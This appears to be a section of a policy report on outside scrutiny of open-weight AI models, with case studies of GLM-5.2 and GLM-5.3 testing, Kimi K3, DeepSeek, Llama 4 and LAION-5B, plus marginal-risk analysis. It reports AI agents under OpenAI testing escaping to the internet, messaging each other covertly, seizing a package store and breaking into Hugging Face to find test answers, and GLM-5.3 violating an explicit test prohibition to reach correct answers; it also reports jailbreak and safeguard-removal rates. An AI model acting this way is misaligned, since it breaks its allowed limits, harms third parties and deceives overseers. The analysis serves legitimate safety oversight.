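Hugging Face hosted more than two million models by 2025, far more than anyone could examine individually. But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a substantial share of the models on public sites are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a fairly small number of originals. In principle this makes scrutiny more efficient, because finding a flaw in an original alerts the users of every model derived from it. It also means that an undetected flaw will spread to those models. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few base models underlie a large share of applications, those applications can fail together.

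The most popular original models have enough users for widespread checking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. But most people download a model to use it, and download counts don't show how many people test it. Research papers are better evidence of serious examination. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, covers more than 250 papers that required access to model weights, often to fine-tune a model or study its internals. This is a lot of skilled attention, and most of it would have been impossible with closed models. But researchers who use a model to study a general question aren't necessarily checking whether that model is safe to use, and 250 papers is a small number compared with two million models.

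Modified versions of a model need their own checks, because a developer tests one set of weights and any later change can undo the result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* notes that no mechanism exists for evaluating modified versions before people use them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard "safety card" to accompany each model. Anyone who fine-tuned or redistributed the model would have to update or replace the card with new evaluations. But the paper concedes that such cards can't ensure that safety survives repeated fine-tuning and redistribution.

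It is hard to establish how often descendants lose their safeguards. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines this in 14 small models from Hugging Face, nine based on Llama and five on Qwen. The researchers chose models with good public documentation and deliberately included unsafe ones, so the sample can show how safeguards weaken but not how often. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules.

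Finding out how many of a model's descendants have adopted its developer's fix requires knowing which models are descendants. Model pages don't always give this information, and methods for working it out from the weights are still limited. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a site the size of Hugging Face with current techniques would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models, and new models arrive every day. Most techniques also assume that a model has a single parent, so they don't handle merged models. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but ordinary compression or fine-tuning may erase it. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence what share of the copies in use has received a particular fix. Developers will also find it hard to enforce licence terms on a model if they can't show that it descends from their own.

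The software around the models gets more attention than the models themselves, and companies seem to help. In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Haese and Peukert describe a study of 13,740 open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. After a company began contributing to a project, contributions from outsiders rose and stayed higher for the following year, and the project's owners also contributed more. If volunteers were simply free riding, they would have left the work to the company's paid staff. Haese and Peukert found a similar pattern when Microsoft adopted Chromium for its Edge browser. New contributors arrived, reports of vulnerabilities rose sharply, and Microsoft and Google began to coordinate their repairs.

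Haese and Peukert's study is some of the best evidence that openness and commercial interest can reinforce each other, but it has limits, which they partly acknowledge. Companies may prefer to join projects that are already growing, in which case some of the increase would have happened anyway. More contributions also don't give outsiders control, since the main sponsor can still change direction, as the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch did when it changed its licence in 2021. The study counted contributions to AI projects, not safety tests. And outsiders can't contribute repairs to the weights of Qwen or Llama as they can to a shared program.

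### The models that nobody can download

These surveys cover only models that the public can obtain, and the strongest models are not among them. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on a widely used index of AI ability on September 1, 2026, and open models held the next four. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which is also closed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited its cybersecurity model to vetted users in the same week.

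Outsiders can query a closed model that is on sale, but not one that a company uses only internally or shares only with selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and unreleased models can cause trouble before the public has access to them. Reading published weights would not have warned Hugging Face about the OpenAI models that broke into its systems in July.

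Defenders of openness reply that open models still help people oversee closed ones by giving them a basis for comparison. This is partly right. Outsiders can develop a test on an open model and then ask why a closed model's developer hasn't reported its result on that test. Closed developers also frequently adopt safety techniques and practices first worked out on open models, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Similarly, when a company claims that it can't reveal how it got its training data, critics can point to IBM, which sells AI to businesses and disclosed every item on that topic in the transparency index.

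Comparing open and closed models is less useful for studying new capabilities. Open models lag behind closed ones, so when a closed model first becomes able to do something dangerous, outsiders may have no open model on which to study it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models. These weaknesses are harder to find through a closed service because the company controls and monitors its use.

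## Cases in which outsiders found problems, and what followed

Individual cases can show what happens after an outsider finds a problem, which counts of tests and disclosures don't. For each case, the relevant questions are who found the problem, what access they had, how long after release they found it, and which of the five functions of oversight followed. Every case involves some detection, because otherwise nobody would have written about it, so the cases differ most in correction, sanction and prevention.

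### GLM-5.2: 22 days from release to assessment

The fullest record concerns the GLM models of the Chinese company Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 with open weights on June 16, 2026. Within nine days, two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had evaluated the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, completed its assessment on July 8, 22 days after the release, and published the findings on July 17 (CAISI, 2026).

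CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it didn't need Z.ai's permission or service. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it tested the compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer its own customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure that a faulty set-up was not distorting the results. With closed American models, CAISI had to use the developers' services. To measure the models' full abilities, it also needed non-public versions without the services' safeguards.

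One of the tests was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers developed. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI also checked Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

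The results on safeguards were mixed. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards). But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without giving a malicious reason. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI left the trained safeguards in place, but anyone with the weights can remove them, so these figures are a lower bound on the possible misuse.

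Z.ai had published no results on the model's hacking ability, its safeguards, or whether outsiders could hijack it through instructions hidden in emails and documents, so CAISI's assessment gave users information that the developer had not. Inspection and detection worked well and quickly in this case, but a government agency did the work, so the case is better evidence for the weak claim than for the strong one.

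### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on August 14, four weeks after CAISI published its findings. The company had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise in controlled environments, and judged it so capable that it withheld the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening. Axios reported that only selected security partners could use the model during that time. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying a delayed release of weights on safety grounds. Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it did not remain independent of the company.

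This two-week delay is the clearest example of prevention in the GLM case, and Z.ai imposed it on itself. It was shorter than the time CAISI had needed for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed all the improvement to further training, according to eWeek. Even during the delay, therefore, anyone could download GLM-5.2 and train it further, although matching Z.ai's results would have taken considerable skill and computing power.

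Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

Z.ai did disclose more this time. It published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks, whereas CAISI had found no such results for GLM-5.2. The scores also advertised the model, so Z.ai may have published them as much for marketing as because of outside pressure.

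### Four tests of the same model

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, about three weeks after the weights were due. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time, but roughly four months behind the leading American systems.

Anthropic followed on September 29 with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. By the next day, people were circulating copies of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3...* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder.

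Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a finding that open weights are spreading dangerous abilities supports its decision to keep Mythos closed. Its results on capability agree fairly well with CAISI's. The comparison of safeguards is harder to interpret because Claude's customers presumably face filters on Anthropic's service as well as the model's training, while someone with a private copy of GLM-5.3 faces only the training. The comparison therefore shows what an attacker would encounter, but not which company trains its models better. Other researchers can freely repeat Anthropic's tests on GLM-5.3, but they need Anthropic's permission to repeat those on Mythos Preview.

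In late October the AI security company Irregular reported testing GLM-5.3, using the official weights, on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. The model had to choose a route into a network, coordinate its steps and recover from failures, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). It refused none of the tasks and completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

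Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model's memory of the original code had helped. This broke no rule in the test, and closed models do it too, but such tests can therefore overstate a model's skill at finding new flaws. Irregular then explicitly prohibited the model from reproducing remembered code. GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way, so a company that checked only the answers would have missed the violation.

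The last of the four tests at first greatly understated GLM-5.3's ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the UK's AISI, ran GLM-5.3 on the same 41 V8 flaws that CAISI had used for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 the institute had measured for GLM-5.2. Its staff examined the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that affected how the test passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, then ran both models again. GLM-5.3 now averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level of attack on eight flaws, while GLM-5.2 reached it on none, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

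If the institute had stopped after the first run, it would have reassured people about the most capable open-weight hacking model then available. On October 2, it had reported that advanced attack abilities had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. It based that conclusion on GLM-5.2, though Z.ai had released the successor several weeks earlier. The institute published its corrected results on October 30.

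Converted to a common scale, the ExploitBench results look like this:

| Who ran the test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 21% | about 61% | 38% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21% | 52% | 33% |
| Z.ai | none published | about 54% | not included |

CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 counts the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the Japanese institute generally allowed one, so some of the difference between their figures is expected. Their results otherwise agree well, which gives some support to Z.ai's own figure. The agreement also eases a reasonable doubt about the impartiality of CAISI, an American agency comparing Chinese models with American ones.

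These results don't mean that GLM-5.3 can break into any computer running Chrome. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute cautioned that the test ran V8 by itself, without the browser's other defences, and that all the flaws were already public, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of them. The institute also warned that a poor score in one set-up doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability, because attackers can give an open-weight model different tools and information.

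Some of this testing was possible without open weights. The Japanese institute tested Opus 4.8, a closed model, alongside the two GLM models. But with public weights, testers don't need a developer's permission, know that the version they test won't change, and don't risk having the developer close their account for requesting attacks.

### Whether Z.ai corrected anything

Neither the coverage of these tests nor the framework Z.ai published in November mentions a repaired version of GLM-5.3, so it is unclear whether Z.ai changed the model. AsiaOne reported that Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings. An analyst at the research firm Omdia predicted that China's leading laboratories would introduce corrective measures.

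In July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 never refused tasks that involved building attacks. Z.ai said in August that it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks, but in October Irregular found that the model refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. The two sets of tasks differed, and Z.ai may have improved the model's response to openly malicious requests. Still, the weakness CAISI reported seems to have persisted in the next release, which was also more capable of doing harm.

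Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai explain in their November framework why a repaired version would have had limited effect. One skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, so most people who want an unprotected model don't have to remove them themselves. If a developer discovers after release that a model is unacceptably dangerous, responsibility for limiting the damage passes to the sites that host models and the companies that build on them. The hosting sites have trouble limiting it because restrictions on the original model often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version.

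Tse and colleagues also consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes after release. They credit openness with helping people find and repair flaws sooner, but add that this depends on whether the people around a model have the skills and coordination to act on what they learn.

Their remedy is for developers to do more before release, by testing what a model can do after deliberate tampering, removing dangerous material from the training data, and considering a staged release. They cite Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but they do not give the results of the two weeks of evaluation or discuss what CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular found afterwards. For outsiders, those results would be the best evidence of whether the delay prevented anything.

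### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In the other major case of 2026, Hugging Face was both the outsider that found the problem and the victim. Between July 11 and July 13, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems, looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security signals automatically, and several of those signals together exposed the intrusion. The staff had their own logs but no access to the models responsible. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, they still didn't know whose models these were.

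According to a technical report OpenAI later published, the company noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, told Hugging Face of the connection on July 20, and named itself publicly on July 21, five days after the disclosure. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

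OpenAI had far better access than any outsider could have, and it missed several warnings. In May its agents began leaving one another messages in a store of software packages, and an internal team saw some agents reach the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents taking a hacking test. The staff on duty decided to let the test continue. In early July, agents overloaded the same software store, and responders found that someone had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also describes training runs in which OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded models for this kind of behaviour.

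Advocates of open weights can cite Hugging Face's investigation of the attack. The closed models' services refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 logged events in hours, a task it said would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, including passwords and keys, inside the company.

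The day after Hugging Face described this, CAISI published its finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to help build an attack. A model that doesn't refuse requests involving attack code is useful to both investigators and attackers. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A closed developer could solve part of the problem by giving approved investigators a less restricted service, but the data would still have to leave the victim's systems.

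Other parts of the case favour closed models. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release, so OpenAI held the only copies and could contain them. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its own systems, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, steps that would have worked against any attacker. But if the prototype's weights had been public, no one could have stopped other copies from doing the same thing elsewhere.

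Any sanction also depended on OpenAI identifying itself. Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a closed model or an open-weight one. After OpenAI came forward, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it and other states asked it to preserve documents, Axios reported. Someone attacking with a downloaded model would have no similar reason to come forward, and there may be no company with records that could identify them. The subpoena and the preservation requests came from state governments, not from openness or competition, though OpenAI's customers could in principle have punished it too.

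OpenAI eventually invited outsiders to examine the closed models involved. It asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour, and hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. In the weeks after the intrusion, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The public gained useful information, but only after the event and because the companies chose to provide it.

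### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek

Outsiders published findings on Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were due. Moonshot launched the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. CAISI and the UK's AISI published the results of a joint test on July 23. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

They found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows at most that the model can attack small,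 poorly protected companies. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

The finding came four days before an irreversible step, which is about as close to prevention as outside testing got in these cases. But neither institute had the authority to make a Chinese company wait, and their joint assessment doesn't recommend a delay or record any response from Moonshot. The assessment may even have reassured people, since it placed Kimi K3 below models already on sale. Those models, however, are sold as a service with safeguards that a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 lacks.

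CAISI had taken longer to evaluate DeepSeek's models a year before. On September 30, 2025, it published an evaluation of several of them, for which it had again downloaded the weights. Agents based on R1-0528, released four months earlier, were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on the American models tested to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

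Users who switched to DeepSeek's newer models may have got some improvement. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 suggests that any improvement was limited, because CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. People who kept R1-0528 still have the model that CAISI criticised and are not obliged to replace it.

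### Llama 4 and LAION-5B

Outsiders found problems fastest when a company had exaggerated its results. When Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025, it advertised a score that put its Maverick model second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta said in its announcement that the score came from an "experimental chat version". Within days, users who had downloaded Maverick noticed that it behaved differently from the version on the leaderboard, which gave longer, chattier answers full of emojis. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted the leaderboard's policy as it expected developers to. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could judge for themselves, changed its rules, and added the downloadable version, which ranked about 32nd.

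Open weights helped because people could compare the released Llama 4 model with Meta's claim. LMArena could easily correct the ranking because it controlled the leaderboard. Meta lost some of its reputation, which is the kind of sanction that competition is supposed to provide. But the problem was misleading advertising, which customers can see and care about, and nobody needed to fix the copies of Llama 4 that people had already downloaded.

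In an older case, copies did need repair. LAION-5B, which Blankvoort cited as an example of the value of open data, is a list of more than five billion links to training images. The German nonprofit LAION released it in March 2022. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 entries suspected of leading to child sexual abuse images, and said outside organisations had confirmed about 1,000 of them. The investigators could do this only because the list was public.

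Even so, it took 21 months, although researchers had warned in 2021 about pornographic and violent material in an earlier LAION collection. LAION withdrew the dataset at once and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. It could not recall the copies of the dataset, or the images, that people had already downloaded. Developers had also trained image generators on the original dataset. One of the best known, Stable Diffusion 1.5, disappeared from its official Hugging Face page that month, but other copies remained available.

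### The cases compared

| Case | Who found the problem, and with what access | When | Correction | Sanction or prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, with the weights | 22 days after release | The same weakness seems to appear in GLM-5.3 | None recorded |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Japan's institute, using the public model | About three to nine weeks after the weights were due | No repaired version on record | Z.ai's own two-week delay |
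| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face, with its own logs and no access to the models | Disclosed three days after the intrusion ended | Both companies repaired their systems | State investigations of OpenAI |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI, with limited testing of a hosted model | Seven days after launch, four before the weights were due | None recorded | None recorded |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | CAISI, with the weights | Four months after release | Newer models, for those who switch | None recorded |
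| Llama 4 | Users and LMArena, with the weights and the leaderboard version | Within days of release | LMArena corrected the ranking | Damage to Meta's reputation |
| LAION-5B | Stanford researchers, with the full list of links | 21 months after release | A cleaned version, but old copies remained | Bad publicity |

These cases almost certainly make outside scrutiny look more effective than it is, because the table can't include undiscovered flaws or untested models. CAISI and the other institutes mostly choose models that are famous or unusually capable, so their speed with GLM-5.2 is weak evidence of how quickly anyone tests the thousands of modified versions on Hugging Face. Testers also tend not to publish failed searches. The Japanese institute described its misleading first run, but a less careful tester might have published the 0.61 as a finding, or dropped the test and reported nothing.

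## Tests and records of misuse after open release

Simulated attacks show what GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 can do, but not how many people misuse such models or how much of that misuse would stop if developers kept their weights private. The evidence on these two questions varies with the kind of harm. There are extensive records of sexual images made without consent, few records of hacking with open-weight models, and only tests for biological weapons.

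### What a developer gives up

Critics of open release usually begin with the fact that nobody can undo it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models "come with no undo button". In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this rollback with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which the company could not have taken back from people who had already downloaded it.

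The developer also can't see what people do with a downloaded model. Companies that run models for others can see more, because they know which models their customers use. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers could work with these companies on some monitoring. Tse and colleagues add indirect methods, such as studying the abuse of similar closed models and checking modified versions on public sites, but they concede that these don't fully replace direct monitoring.

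Finally, people can remove a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues write that this can be done to any model with enough training on enough data, so developers can only hope to make it harder. Tse and colleagues point out that running and modifying the largest models already takes a lot of computing power and skill, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups until one of them shares its modified version.

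Closed models also have weaknesses. Users get past their safeguards with clever wording, and some companies offer a fine-tuning service that can override them. The developer of a closed model can still respond to misuse, but this helps only if it notices the misuse and acts. Tse and colleagues exclude the major risk that AI systems will escape human control from their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk.

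Defenders of open release reply that safeguards in the model were never the main protection. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points to social media platforms that moderate content, security companies that repair vulnerabilities, and suppliers of fertilizer and synthetic DNA who control the ingredients of weapons. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed for *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious people elsewhere. The argument about protections outside the model is stronger for weapons that need a physical ingredient than for fake images or malicious code, which a criminal can produce entirely on a private computer.

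### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues argued that a list of bad things people could do with an open model says little by itself, because people could already do many of them. They proposed measuring the marginal risk in six steps. One of their own examples, sexual images of real people made without consent, shows how the steps work:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here individuals or online groups alter pictures of people they know, or of public figures.
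2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older AI techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. The software runs on home computers, so it is hard to control, but social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals across platforms.
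4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. People can adapt an open image generator to depict one particular person, and once they share the adapted version, non-experts can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Closed services can enforce rules against such images. Several real incidents had already harmed people.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the added risk. Popular image generators run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Cracking down on versions tailored to sexual images is feasible, and so is acting against the images themselves.
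6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the old ones, and those driven off large platforms can move to smaller or encrypted ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerably to this risk. They reached the opposite conclusion about models that search software for vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools for that and defenders could use the new models too. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, and that improved models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions were reasonable in February 2024 but are much less certain now that open-weight models can build working attacks.

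Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of those six could establish on its own that open models had increased the danger, though this doesn't make the studies wrong. They acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of release and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

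### When small increments add up

A developer who releases a model slightly more dangerous than the existing ones adds only a small marginal risk. The next developer can then say the same, using the first one's model as the baseline. If each of 20 successive releases makes a certain attack 5% more likely to succeed than the release before it, then even though no single release looks alarming, the attack ends up more than two and a half times as likely to succeed as it was at the start.

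The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and concludes that companies or regulators need to decide how much total risk is tolerable before they measure incremental increases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A developer can compare a new model with a world without modern AI, or with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Only the first comparison shows how much total risk has risen, but AI companies' safety policies don't consistently specify which one they use.

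The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observes that a fixed baseline could also handicap a careful developer whose competitors carry on with weaker safeguards, although it accepts that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep". GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* disputes the common justification that a company leaves total risk unchanged if it only lowers its safeguards to its competitors' level. Accidents such as bad medical advice probably increase with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to them. Many other companies may also lower their safeguards at once if one does. Competition can therefore weaken safety standards even when every company measures its marginal risk honestly.

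### How long closed models stay ahead

How fast the baseline moves depends partly on the capability lag. The most detailed measurement of that lag, published by AISI in July 2026, compared the hacking abilities of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of earlier closed models. AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking an encryption scheme, with five attempts at each. A technical person with little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18 tasks, while the hardest eight normally require more than ten years' experience.

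| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag | Cost per task, closed model | Cost per task, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $12.50 | $0.28 |

The costs cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, and AISI calculated them from the developers' advertised prices.

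AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps in sequence. One network has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Opus 4.5, a model released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for hacking. A full run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although extra attempts don't help with a step the model can't do.

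The overall lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has fewer networks, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. The networks had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warned that the results cover only hacking and don't predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. CAISI later put GLM-5.3 roughly four months behind the leading American systems, so the gap apparently did not widen after those jumps.

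AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a similar model and run it without safeguards. But open-source projects have been slow to patch the vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported, which suggests that four to seven months is too short for unpaid maintainers with long backlogs. It is also far too short to develop most medical defences. The lag protects people only from downloaded models, since attackers can try to misuse closed ones in the meantime.

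### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before releasing a model, developers can estimate the worst that might happen. OpenAI published the fullest attempt, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, who could modify gpt-oss but not build an equivalent model from scratch. They trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology or hacking, and did not release those versions.

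OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss models mainly with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On another set of tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that was already available.

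The extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not help, and most of its failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" capability in biology or hacking. OpenAI released gpt-oss after judging that it might slightly increase the biological abilities of open-weight models.

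The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not modify those models in the same way. But they may have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss itself could become, because their training sets were small and their tools simple. They warned that developers should consider total risk as well as marginal risk, since a series of open releases could raise the risk to a dangerous level without any clear jump.

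Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises such release decisions for relying on a standard that changes and on a company's own framework, without external oversight. It adds that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. The criticism is only partly fair to OpenAI, which asked outsiders to comment on its method and also used a fixed threshold. But OpenAI alone made the final decision, and the result applies only to gpt-oss. On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 already matched a closed model released about ten months after o3.

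### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Removing a model's safeguards can't reveal dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several fairly small models, with 6.9 billion weights each, from scratch. For some of them, they first removed documents on biology topics that might be useful to a weapon-maker. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The stricter version removed about 8% to 9% of all documents, many of them harmless.

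The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models still knew little about it, whereas earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had usually failed within several hundred steps. Training on ordinary text didn't bring the knowledge back either, so filtering would also help keep well-meaning users from undoing the safeguard by accident.

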